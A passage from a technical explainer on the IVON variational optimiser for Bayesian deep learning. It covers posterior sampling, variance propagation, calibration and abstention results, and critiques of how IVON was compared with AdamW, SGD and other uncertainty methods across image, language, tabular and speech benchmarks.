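### How many samples to draw

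Each sample requires one forward pass. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson et al., 2024) reports that a ViT-Base image transformer took 3.7 milliseconds for one ordinary pass and 208 milliseconds for 50 samples from an IVON posterior.

A single sample usually predicts worse than the mean network, because a random step away from m tends to raise the loss. Averaging has to recover this before it gains anything. Let p be the probability that a sampled network gives to the right answer, with average p̄ and variance s² across samples. A second-order expansion of the logarithm gives the expected NLL with M samples:

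expected NLL ≈ −ln p̄ + s²/(2Mp̄²)

The second term is the penalty for using a finite number of samples. It halves each time M doubles, so it falls to an eighth of its single-sample value with eight samples and to less than 2 per cent with 64.

Published ImageNet results fit this rule well. In their 2026 paper on sampling-free uncertainty, Wieczorek and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 networks that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON. They measured an NLL of 0.91 with two samples and 0.89 with four. If doubling the samples halves the penalty, the NLL should level off at about 0.87. Shen and colleagues had reported 0.869 with 64 samples and 0.884 for the mean network.

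On GPT-2, averaging improved on the mean network only with more than about eight samples. If the same rule holds for GPT-2, the full average's advantage over the mean network is at most about an eighth of its advantage over a single sample. For language models of this kind, averaging therefore takes a lot of computation for a small improvement in NLL.

The gain is much larger when the mean network is badly overconfident. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using 64 samples cut NLL from 1.284 to 0.912 and ECE from 0.152 to 0.021, and raised accuracy from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), using eight samples reduced ECE on one task from 9.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

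Accuracy, calibration and abstention do not improve at the same rate. These are Wieczorek and colleagues' averages over six image and image-text benchmarks:

| | Mean network | Two samples | Four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| ECE (%) | 5.42 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| Coverage at 0.5% risk (%) | 14.6 | 16.7 | 18.6 |
| Average error rate over all coverage levels (%) | 6.39 | 6.84 | 6.52 |

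Compared with the mean network, two samples halve the ECE but lose 0.8 points of accuracy. They also rank inputs worse overall (bottom row), yet increase coverage under a strict risk limit. Even two samples apparently expose some of the mean network's most confident mistakes, while their added noise worsens the ranking of less certain inputs. The mean network is therefore the better choice when accuracy matters most, but two samples may be better when very few of the answers can be wrong.

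Gains level off at different numbers of samples. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond 64 samples, and Li and colleagues found that about 50 were enough for ViT-Base, but used 1,000 for small fully connected networks. A sensible way to choose M is to plot validation NLL against it and stop where the curve flattens. Any abstention threshold should be set with the M that the deployed system will use, because the scores shift as M changes.

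If you only have time for a few passes, you can also shrink the noise. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) studied fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the pretrained weights fixed. On most datasets, averaging predictions over posterior samples improved ECE, NLL and the Brier score compared with the mean network, but accuracy fell a little, perhaps because the average used few samples. Noise levels between the mean network and the full posterior traded accuracy against calibration. Raising λ after training gives these intermediate levels by shrinking every σ, an adjustment that *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) also examined.

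### Carrying a mean and a variance through the network

Variance propagation replaces repeated sampling with a single pass that takes more compute than each sampled pass. It represents each activation by a mean and a variance, and each layer has a rule for computing the means and variances of its outputs from those of its inputs.

The rule for a linear layer follows from elementary probability. Let input activation j have mean μⱼ and variance vⱼ, and let its weight have posterior mean mⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The bias has mean m_b and standard deviation σ_b. The output y then has

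mean of y = Σ mⱼμⱼ + m_b

variance of y = Σ [(σⱼ² + mⱼ²)vⱼ + σⱼ²μⱼ²] + σ_b²

The term mⱼ²vⱼ carries uncertainty from earlier layers, σⱼ²μⱼ² adds uncertainty about this layer's weights, and σⱼ²vⱼ is their interaction. For example, suppose two inputs have means 1 and 2 and variances 0 and 0.1, and their weights have means 0.5 and −0.3, each with σ = 0.1. Ignoring the bias, the output has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 0.009 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.06, so its standard deviation is about 0.245.

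The rule assumes that the weights and the incoming activations are all independent. Activations in a real network are correlated because they depend on the same earlier weights. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, storing their full covariances in a transformer would take between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much memory.

Activation functions are harder because they are not linear. Streamlining, Li and colleagues' method, replaces each function with a straight line that touches it at the input's mean. If the output in the example goes into a ReLU, that line is flat because the mean is negative, so Streamlining gives the unit a mean and variance of 0. But the input is a Gaussian with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.245, which is positive about a third of the time. The exact mean of the ReLU's output is 0.056, and its exact standard deviation is 0.109.

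Calibrated Variance Propagation (Wieczorek et al., June 2026) uses this exact calculation. ReLU and GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, have formulas that are exact for Gaussian inputs, and there are close approximations for sigmoid and tanh.

The main new rule is for normalisation layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's D activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the divisor itself depends on uncertain quantities. Streamlining computes the divisor from the activation means alone. Calibrated Variance Propagation uses the expected squared spread instead:

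E[s²] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)v̄

Here s²(μ) is the spread of the activation means and v̄ is the average of the activation variances. Fixing the divisor this way makes the layer linear, so the earlier rule applies. If s²(μ) is 1 and v̄ is 0.5, a wide layer divides by about 1.22 instead of 1, which moves every normalised mean 18 per cent closer to zero. Uncertain inputs therefore produce less extreme activations. In Streamlining, by contrast, the means stay identical to those of the mean network up to the class scores.

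Other parts of a transformer need cruder approximations. Attention weights determine how much each image patch or word draws on the others. Both methods calculate these weights from means alone, so they ignore any uncertainty about where the network should attend. Residual connections add a block's input to its output. Both methods add the two variances as though input and output were independent, an assumption that Li and colleagues single out as potentially harmful.

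The network outputs a Gaussian over each class score. Calibrated Variance Propagation draws many sets of scores from these Gaussians, applies the softmax to each set and averages the probabilities. This takes very little time because it repeats only the softmax, not the rest of the network.

### Correcting the accumulated error

The errors from these assumptions build up with depth. Calibrated Variance Propagation therefore multiplies the variance by a learned positive factor before each activation function and normalisation layer, and uses another factor for the class scores. It fits the factors by minimising NLL on held-out data while every other parameter stays fixed. Streamlining has one such factor, at the output.

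Removing any one of three parts of the method made abstention worse. Averaged over the six benchmarks, coverage at 0.5 per cent risk was 19.1 per cent for the full method, 16.3 with Streamlining's normalisation rule, 17.4 with its straight-line activations and 16.6 with a single output factor, with standard errors of around half a point. Adding per-layer factors to Streamlining raised its coverage only from 15.4 to 15.6 per cent.

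Some fitted factors are extreme. The factor on the class scores exceeded 100 for one model on NLVR2 and fell below 0.1 for a model on VQAv2. The final variance is therefore partly tuned to the validation set, and its size may not reflect the posterior's own uncertainty.

### Comparison with temperature scaling and sampling

Temperature scaling is the alternative that takes the least compute, because it needs only the mean network and one constant fitted on held-out data. Wieczorek and colleagues compared it with sampling and propagation on the ImageNet ResNet-50, using the same held-out data for every method that needs calibration.

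| Method | Relative time | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) | Coverage at 0.5% risk (%) | Coverage at 1% risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2 | 0.89 | 3.48 | 7.1 | 23.7 |
| Mean network, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 10.2 | 23.5 |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 76.4 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 76.9 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 10.3 | 23.0 |
| Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2 | 0.88 | 1.43 | 10.1 | 23.3 |
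| Calibrated Variance Propagation | 2.9 | 77.5 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 10.8 | 23.8 |

Averaging over two posterior samples gives the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy and the highest NLL. ECE rises from 1.18 per cent with two samples to 1.60 per cent with four, and Shen and colleagues measured 2.2 per cent with 64. More samples lower the average confidence and, here, raise accuracy, so the growing gap between the two is almost certainly underconfidence. Fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions can correct it.

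On ImageNet, temperature scaling calibrates nearly as well as the other methods and takes a third of propagation's running time. Propagation has better NLL and accuracy, roughly matching the 0.869 and 77.5 per cent that Shen and colleagues obtained from 64 samples.

Abstention depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, and temperature scaling can change that ranking when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image's top class scores 1 point above the runner-up and far above the rest, for a confidence of 0.73, while another image's top class scores 6 points above each of 99 other classes, for a confidence of 0.80. Dividing the scores by 1.5 changes the confidences to 0.66 and 0.36, which reverses their order.

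Such reversals are not guaranteed to improve the ranking, and in practice their effect is small and inconsistent. On ImageNet, temperature scaling raised coverage at 0.5 per cent risk from 7.1 to 10.2 per cent but slightly lowered it at 1 per cent risk. On CIFAR-100, it lowered coverage at 0.5 per cent risk from 39.2 to 37.4 per cent, whereas four samples raised it to 44.9 per cent and propagation to 45.1 per cent. Over all six benchmarks, temperature scaling cut ECE from 5.42 to 2.98 per cent but raised coverage only from 14.6 to 14.9 per cent.

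The difference is clearest for BEiT-3 and ViLT, two transformers that process images and text together. Coverage here is measured at 0.5 per cent risk, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | VQAv2, BEiT-3: coverage | ECE | VQAv2, ViLT: coverage | ECE | NLVR2, BEiT-3: coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 13.8 | 3.83 | 2.4 | 7.72 | 8.5 | 5.92 |
| Mean network, temperature scaling | 13.8 | 3.74 | 2.5 | 7.68 | 8.5 | 1.21 |
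| Two samples | 13.7 | 2.53 | 7.6 | 2.90 | 10.7 | 4.48 |
| Four samples | 15.6 | 2.15 | 10.5 | 2.06 | 14.0 | 3.93 |
| Streamlining | 13.8 | 3.79 | 2.6 | 7.70 | 8.2 | 1.38 |
| Calibrated Variance Propagation | 17.3 | 3.17 | 10.8 | 3.69 | 14.6 | 1.27 |

Propagation has the highest coverage in all three cases, although its lead over four samples on NLVR2 and ViLT is within the noise. Using four samples gives better calibration than propagation on VQAv2. Temperature scaling has little effect there, even on calibration, because these models give each possible answer its own yes-or-no probability, and one constant for all 3,129 answers corrects little.

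Vector scaling, which fits a separate scale and offset for each answer, works better on VQAv2. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of BEiT-3's mean network from 3.9 to 1.4 per cent, and coverage rose from 14.1 to 15.7 per cent. Without scaling, 64 samples gave coverage of 17.2 per cent with the plain average and 18.1 per cent with the standard deviation subtracted. Propagation reached 17.3 per cent, about the same as the plain average, with roughly 1/28 of the computation.

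Streamlining's results closely follow those of temperature scaling, so calibration may account for much of the gain in its original evaluation. Li and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.023 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.047 for prediction with 50 samples, and a lower NLL. But they fitted an output factor for Streamlining on validation data and made no such correction to the sampled predictions. They also measured its running time of 4.4 milliseconds, barely longer than an ordinary pass, on a network with a posterior over only some layers in its last two blocks.

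### What propagation does not yet cover

Propagation must store a variance for each weight and activation alongside its mean, which roughly doubles the memory for a forward pass. Wieczorek and colleagues tested it only with IVON posteriors, and only on image classifiers and encoder models that choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model that generates text feeds each chosen word back in as input, and no experiment has shown how the variances should carry over from one word to the next.

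The Gaussian assumption is also restrictive, since the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) derives the exact output distribution of a Bayesian ReLU layer and builds a sampling-free training method on it. The method had the best calibration of those tested on CIFAR-100. It also estimated the risk of extreme values accurately in regression problems where the other methods underestimated it.

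Wieczorek and colleagues leave out-of-distribution detection to future work, so nobody knows whether their propagated variances grow on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues ran a few small tests of Streamlining on such inputs. They plotted the entropy of a CIFAR-10 model's predictions on CIFAR-10 test images and on SVHN's house numbers. The two distributions separated clearly, although the model was slightly underconfident on the familiar images. A small network trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images also separated them clearly from MNIST's digits. They also rotated an MNIST network's test digits by up to 180 degrees. As the rotation increased, Streamlining had a lower NLL than sampling from the IVON posterior, at similar accuracy.

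## Comparing against AdamW, SGD and other uncertainty methods

A variational optimiser changes the final weights, because weight noise moves the mean, and it also changes prediction, which averages many networks instead of running one. Comparing a single score for IVON with one for AdamW cannot separate these effects and does not show the extra computation that averaging takes.

### A protocol for fair comparisons

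1. Give every method the same number of tuning runs on the same validation data, and search the settings that matter most for each. For SGD and AdamW these are the learning rate and weight decay. For IVON they are the learning rate, h₀ and λ.
2. On image networks, include SGD as well as AdamW.
3. Report IVON's mean network and its posterior average separately.
4. Fit a temperature on held-out data for every method, including the averaged predictions, and report calibration before and after.
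5. State how many training runs and forward passes each method takes, and include a deep ensemble with the same budget.
6. Use at least five seeds, report the spread, and count the runs that failed.

The choice of baseline can affect the comparison more than anything else on this list. When Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, IVON's accuracy was 11.0 percentage points above AdamW's but only 0.7 above SGD's. Poor tuning can also make IVON look worse, as it probably did when Herbrich and colleagues left h₀ out of their hyperparameter search.

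Scoring the mean network separately shows how much of the gain comes without sampling. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, for example, AdamW's ECE averaged 16.2 per cent over three tasks. IVON's mean network reduced it to 11.7 per cent, and averaging eight samples reduced it slightly further, to 10.0 per cent.

Computation is harder to match because the methods use it at different stages. An ensemble of five networks takes five training runs and five forward passes per prediction, while IVON takes one training run and, in most published tests, 64 passes per prediction. Matching the passes makes more sense for a team that trains once and then answers millions of queries, and matching the training runs for a team that retrains often. None of the comparisons below follows all six steps.

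### MC dropout, SWAG, Laplace and deep ensembles

*MC dropout* trains a network with dropout and keeps dropout on at test time. Each pass uses a different random set of units, and the method averages the predictions. It needs almost no new code, but the user fixes the amount of noise through the dropout rate. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports the objection that the distribution dropout defines over the weights does not narrow as data accumulate, even though a posterior should.

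*SWAG* (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) runs SGD until it has nearly converged, then continues at a constant learning rate, records the weights along the way, and fits a Gaussian to them. The covariance usually includes a low-rank part, so SWAG can represent some correlations between weights that a mean-field posterior ignores.

The *Laplace approximation*, which Badam also uses, fits a Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary trained network. To save memory, many users apply it only to the last layer and treat the weights in earlier layers as certain.

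A *deep ensemble* trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. The networks can settle in different regions of weight space, or *modes*, whereas IVON, SWAG and Laplace each model the region around one solution. Neither deep ensembles nor MC dropout directly minimises a divergence from the exact posterior, and neither would recover the posterior even with unlimited computation. This theoretical weakness is weak evidence of how well they predict.

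### VOGN on ImageNet in 2019

Osawa and colleagues produced the first strong ImageNet results for a variational optimiser of this kind. They trained a ResNet-18 for 90 epochs with each of these methods:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 82.6 | 67.8 | 1.38 | 0.067 |
| Adam | 81.0 | 66.4 | 1.44 | 0.064 |
| MC dropout | 73.0 | 65.6 | 1.43 | 0.012 |
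| VOGN without weight noise | 85.3 | 65.8 | 1.60 | 0.128 |
| VOGN | 73.9 | 67.4 | 1.37 | 0.029 |

VOGN matched SGD's NLL, came within half a point of its accuracy, and had less than half its calibration error. The most informative comparison is with the version without weight noise, which uses the same kind of curvature-scaled step. That version fitted the training images best but had the worst NLL and calibration error. VOGN's good calibration therefore came from the weight noise, whether during training, at prediction or both, not from the curvature-scaled steps.

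MC dropout had the lowest ECE, but Osawa and colleagues had to tune its dropout rate excessively to achieve this. On CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-18, its ECE was 0.166, twice Adam's. VOGN was more consistent and, by the paper's count, was best or tied for best on 10 of 15 scores across five combinations of network and dataset.

The CIFAR-10 baselines in that paper were weak by later standards. With a ResNet-18, Adam reached 86.0 per cent accuracy and VOGN 84.3 per cent, and there was no SGD run. Five years later, Shen and colleagues reached 94.0 per cent with SGD and a ResNet-18. The 2019 results showed that variational training could work on ImageNet, which Bayes by Backprop had not achieved, but they are poor evidence that VOGN was the best way to train a small image classifier.

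### IVON on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained a larger network, a ResNet-50 with 26 million weights, for 200 epochs:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2 | 1.018 | 0.066 | 0.349 |
| SGD | 76.6 | 0.917 | 0.038 | 0.326 |
| IVON, mean network | 77.3 | 0.884 | 0.035 | 0.316 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5 | 0.869 | 0.022 | 0.315 |

IVON beat SGD on every score. The mean network alone accounts for most of its lead in accuracy and NLL, and it takes no more computation at test time than SGD's network. But the mean network's ECE was nearly the same as SGD's, and IVON reached 0.022 only by averaging predictions over posterior samples.

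That part of the advantage is the least secure, because Shen and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to SGD or AdamW. In later tests by Wieczorek and colleagues, temperature scaling alone gave IVON's mean network a lower ECE than using 64 samples did. SGD's network would probably improve similarly. SGD's accuracy also varied more between runs than IVON's, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so IVON's 0.8-point lead in accuracy is likely but not certain.

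### CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the size of the network

On smaller datasets, the benefit of averaging depends on the network. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. Shen and colleagues trained the same four architectures on it and on CIFAR-100, using 64 samples for the averages:

| Data and network | Weights | NLL: SGD | NLL: IVON mean | NLL: IVON average | ECE: SGD | ECE: IVON mean | ECE: IVON average |
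|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 0.27M | 1.173 | 1.168 | 1.113 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1M | 1.230 | 1.118 | 0.940 | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 4M | 1.204 | 1.149 | 0.884 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 11M | 1.083 | 1.284 | 0.912 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 0.27M | 1.989 | 2.014 | 2.017 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
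| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1M | 1.913 | 1.675 | 1.644 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 4M | 2.040 | 1.584 | 1.550 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 11M | 1.811 | 1.776 | 1.528 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |

Averaged IVON beat SGD in seven of the eight cases, with accuracy gains of 0.7 to 2.9 points and much lower calibration errors. IVON's mean network, used without sampling, was less reliable. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its NLL and ECE were clearly worse than SGD's.

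The exception is ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, where SGD had an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.060 for averaged IVON, and slightly better accuracy and NLL. With only 272,000 weights for 200 classes, this network is probably too small to fit the training images closely, so it never becomes overconfident and averaging has no excess confidence to remove. Averaging did help the same architecture on CIFAR-100, an easier task. IVON's calibration gains are therefore largest where ordinary training overfits, and a small network on a hard task may not benefit.

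Averaging can also perform worse than the mean network for no obvious reason. Shen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on IMDB film reviews. The mean network had an accuracy of 89.6 per cent and an NLL of 0.428. Averaging 64 samples worsened these to 87.7 per cent and 0.568, although it improved the Brier score. On the AG News topic classification dataset, the two performed almost identically, and both did much better than SGD.

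### Were SGD and AdamW tuned fairly?

For the CIFAR and TinyImageNet runs, Shen and colleagues tuned IVON, SGD and AdamW only for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The comparison between IVON and SGD is reasonably fair, because neither was tuned again for each new problem. SGD may even have had a slight advantage, since its learning rate of 0.1 was the largest that stayed stable across all the networks and datasets.

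The comparison with AdamW is much less fair, because AdamW had very little weight decay. Shen and colleagues set weight decay to 0.0002 for every method. With AdamW's peak learning rate of 0.002, this removed at most 0.00004 per cent of each weight per step, or less than 8 per cent over the 200,000 steps of a CIFAR run. SGD's decay was at least 50 times stronger per step.

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, AdamW trained with almost no effective weight decay, which probably explains much of its overfitting. It trailed IVON by 4 to 15 accuracy points on those datasets, but by only 2.3 points on ImageNet, where its weight decay was 0.1. ImageNet is also far larger and harder to overfit, so comparing the gaps doesn't cleanly test this explanation. Still, the double-digit leads over AdamW are weak evidence for IVON. On one TinyImageNet network, only one of five AdamW runs converged, even after a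 rerun with a lower learning rate.

### GPT-2

Shen and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. They scored them by perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token:

| Weights | AdamW | IVON | Difference in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

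These gains don't require averaging at test time, and they did not shrink as the models grew. Training loss was also as low as AdamW's or lower, so the gains don't come only from less overfitting.

Shen and colleagues tuned AdamW and IVON differently. They took AdamW's settings from earlier work on Sophia, another second-order optimiser, without adjusting the learning rate for model size. For IVON, they ran a grid search on a smaller model and lowered the learning rate for the larger ones. They did, however, improve on common practice for AdamW by decaying both optimisers' learning rates to zero.

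AdamW could also have used IVON's extra running time for more training. A better learning rate or a longer run might remove a difference as small as 0.03 in NLL, and no spread between seeds is reported for comparison. The GPT-2 results are strong evidence that IVON can train a language model as well as a standard AdamW recipe, but it is still unclear whether it would beat a well-tuned AdamW at equal running time.

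### CIFAR-10, where all the methods meet

In the broadest comparison, Shen and colleagues trained the smallest network, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with ten methods and five seeds per method. BBB stands for Bayes by Backprop.

| Method | Training runs | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 90.0 | 0.589 | 0.074 | 0.170 |
| SGD | 1 | 91.9 | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
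| BBB | 1 | 91.1 | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.139 |
| Laplace, last layer | 1 | 91.5 | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 91.9 | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| SWAG | 1 | 92.5 | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.112 |
| VOGN | 1 | 92.4 | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.111 |
| IVON | 1 | 92.7 | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
| Deep ensemble of SGD networks | 5 | 93.6 | 0.198 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Five-model IVON | 5 | 94.4 | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.087 |

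Among the methods that train once, IVON has the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score, but its lead over VOGN and SWAG is small. MC dropout matches IVON's calibration with half as many samples (32 instead of 64) and a one-line change to the network.

Some of the competing methods might improve with more tuning. VOGN used IVON's settings. MC dropout used a fixed rate of 0.05, although Osawa and colleagues had found the method highly sensitive to that rate. Laplace used a prior precision of 10, chosen to match the other methods' weight decay, although users can adjust that precision without retraining the network. SGD's settings are also somewhat unclear, because the paper gives a learning rate of 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another for what appear to be the same runs.

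The deep ensemble beats a single IVON model on everything except ECE. It takes five training runs instead of one, but each prediction needs only five forward passes, compared with 64 for IVON with 64 samples. When most of the computation is inference, the ensemble is both better and faster. IVON is more attractive when training five networks is impractical, though it may then have to use only a few samples or the mean network alone.

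### Why five IVON models have a worse ECE

Combining five separately trained IVON models gives a posterior that is a mixture of five Gaussians. This mixture beats the SGD ensemble on accuracy, NLL and Brier score, but its ECE is twice as high.

The highest probability in an average of several predictions can't exceed the average of their highest probabilities, so a combined model is at most as confident as its members are on average. A single IVON model is 92.7 per cent accurate with an ECE of 0.008, so its mean confidence is at most about 93.5 per cent. The combined model's mean confidence can't be higher than that, but its accuracy is 94.4 per cent, so it must be underconfident.

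Individual SGD networks are overconfident, with an ECE of 0.040, and averaging the predictions of five removes most of the overconfidence. Averaging five IVON networks makes the predictions underconfident and raises ECE, because the individual networks are already well calibrated. A temperature below 1, fitted on held-out data, would sharpen the averaged predictions and probably correct most of this underconfidence.

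On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Shen and colleagues found IVON best when the corruption was mild, but SWAG clearly better when it was severe.

### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

All these tests score predictions against correct labels. A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference instead scored how closely each entry's predictions matched those of the exact Bayesian posterior. The organisers, Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues, argue in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) that a method that approximates the posterior well should be more dependable across many uses than one that happens to do well on a particular task.

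The reference came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run on hundreds of specialised processors. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* explains that so much hardware was necessary because a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The method produces exact samples only in the limit of an infinitely long run, so the reference is an approximation, though far better than any practical method can provide.

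The competition scored classification entries on *agreement* and *total variation distance*. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the entry and the reference choose the same class. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over inputs. If the reference gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the entry gives each 0.5, the distance for that input is 0.2. For regression, the competition used a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become another.

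An earlier version of IVON won both tracks with the five-model mixture. These are the leading entries, along with a later run of the current algorithm. MedMNIST is a collection of medical images, and UCI is a regression task.

| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement (%) | CIFAR-10 distance | MedMNIST agreement (%) | MedMNIST distance | UCI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: five-model IVON, earlier version | 78.7 | 0.198 | 88.4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
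| Second: several SWAG runs combined | 77.8 | 0.219 | 89.0 | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Third: sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3 | 0.210 | 87.5 | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Five-model IVON, current version | 78.2 | 0.204 | 89.1 | 0.097 | 0.075 |

The margins between the top entries were narrow, and on MedMNIST the combined SWAG runs were slightly closer to the reference than the winner was. Even the winner's predicted class differed from the reference's on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 inputs.

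The result supports mixtures more than it supports IVON alone. Wilson and colleagues note that all the winning entries covered several modes, and they conclude that deep ensembles should not count as a "non-Bayesian" alternative. Similarly, in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, ensembles' predictions were closer to the reference than those of standard variational inference with one Gaussian. That comparison did not include IVON, but IVON's posterior is also a single Gaussian.

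### Tabular models

Independent groups have since tested IVON on different kinds of networks. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that take a whole table of labelled examples as input and predict the labels of new rows in one pass. The training data is a practically endless supply of synthetic tables, so the number of training examples N has no natural value and λ becomes a free setting. They chose λ by search, which gave values between 1.9 million and 19.2 million.

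The table below shows the percentage by which averaging improved the mean log-probability of the right answer on 30 real datasets. The baseline is the average single member for deep ensembles and the mean network for IVON. The models had trained on tables of up to 1,024 rows, so 10,000 rows is well outside that range.

| Weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 64 samples, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 64 samples, 10,000 rows |
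|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | +3.10 | +2.48 | +2.65 | −0.24 |
| 2 million | +2.89 | +0.65 | +2.56 | −0.04 |
| 7.5 million | +2.67 | +0.44 | +2.82 | −0.14 |
| 9 million | +1.69 | +0.18 | +1.81 | −0.06 |

Sampling from IVON's posterior helped within the training range, but the gain nearly vanished as the models grew. Sampling did not help beyond that range. On a second collection of 170 classification datasets, using 64 samples changed the NLL by less than 0.003 for the three sizes tested. A single sample was significantly worse than the mean network every time.

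This comparison is fairer to IVON than most. Hülskamp and colleagues searched its settings in two stages and tuned λ and the learning rate for each size. They trained IVON for 200,000 to 300,000 steps, while the members of an ensemble took at most 144,000 to 264,000 steps in total, with the same batch size. Eight IVON samples gave nearly the same results as 64 and take as many passes as an eight-member ensemble. The budgets were therefore similar, and the ensembles gained more from averaging. However, the percentages do not show which final predictor was best, because the baselines differ.

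Hülskamp and colleagues argue that sampling within one solution misses most of the differences between separately trained networks. In their tests, those differences shrank only slowly with more training data or larger models. The competition results favored methods that cover several modes, which fits this explanation well.

### Spiking speech networks

Abdennadher and Garner (2026), in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, tested IVON on spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses when an internal charge passes a threshold. A small change in a weight can make a unit start or stop firing, so the loss changes in jumps. Averaging over weight noise should smooth those jumps, and the loss was visibly smoother in plots around the trained weights.

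| Data | Optimiser | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Digits | Adam | 98.10 | 0.055 | 0.0097 | 0.029 |
| Heidelberg Digits | IVON, 20 samples | 99.51 | 0.023 | 0.0103 | 0.011 |
| Speech Commands | Adam | 77.01 | 0.806 | 0.0224 | 0.318 |
| Speech Commands | IVON, 20 samples | 79.93 | 0.719 | 0.0133 | 0.284 |

On the digits, IVON's errors fell from about 40 to 10 among 2,088 recordings. Calibration was negligibly worse there but better on Speech Commands.

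These numbers are encouraging, but the runs differed in more than the optimiser. Adam used batches of 128, while IVON used 16 on the digits and 32 on the commands. Both trained for 30 epochs, so IVON took about eight times as many steps on the digits and four times as many on the commands. Only Adam's network used dropout, and Abdennadher and Garner froze the running statistics of batch normalisation only for IVON, because this made training more stable.

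Without scores for IVON's mean network or the spread between seeds, the source of the gain is unclear. The digits data also have no separate validation set, although the learning-rate schedule depended on validation performance. If the test recordings were used for validation, they influenced the training of both networks. An Adam run with small batches and no dropout would be easy to do next and could change the comparison considerably.

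### Replication and scale

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) comes closer to the protocol, with separate scores for AdamW, SGD, IVON's mean network and averaged IVON on detecting unfamiliar images. SGD did slightly better than averaged IVON when both were trained on CIFAR-100.

None of these studies repeats the large experiments. Overlapping groups of researchers produced the VOGN and IVON results on ImageNet, and Wieczorek and colleagues reused networks that Shen and colleagues had trained for their later ImageNet measurements. Those measurements confirm how the networks predict, but not that another group could train them equally well.

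As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent repeat of IVON's ImageNet or GPT-2 training runs, or a from-scratch IVON run larger than the GPT-2 model with 773 million weights. The largest network that Hülskamp and colleagues trained with IVON had 9 million weights. The most useful missing experiment is for another group to train a language model of at least GPT-2's size with several seeds, searching AdamW's learning rate and weight decay as thoroughly as IVON's settings and giving both optimisers the same running time.

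## Fine-tuning language and multimodal models that can abstain

Most teams that use a large model fine-tune a pretrained one on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of their own task. With so few examples, many settings of the weights are equally plausible, which is the situation a posterior is meant to describe. Ordinary training also produces some of its worst overconfidence in this situation.

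### How a small dataset produces overconfidence

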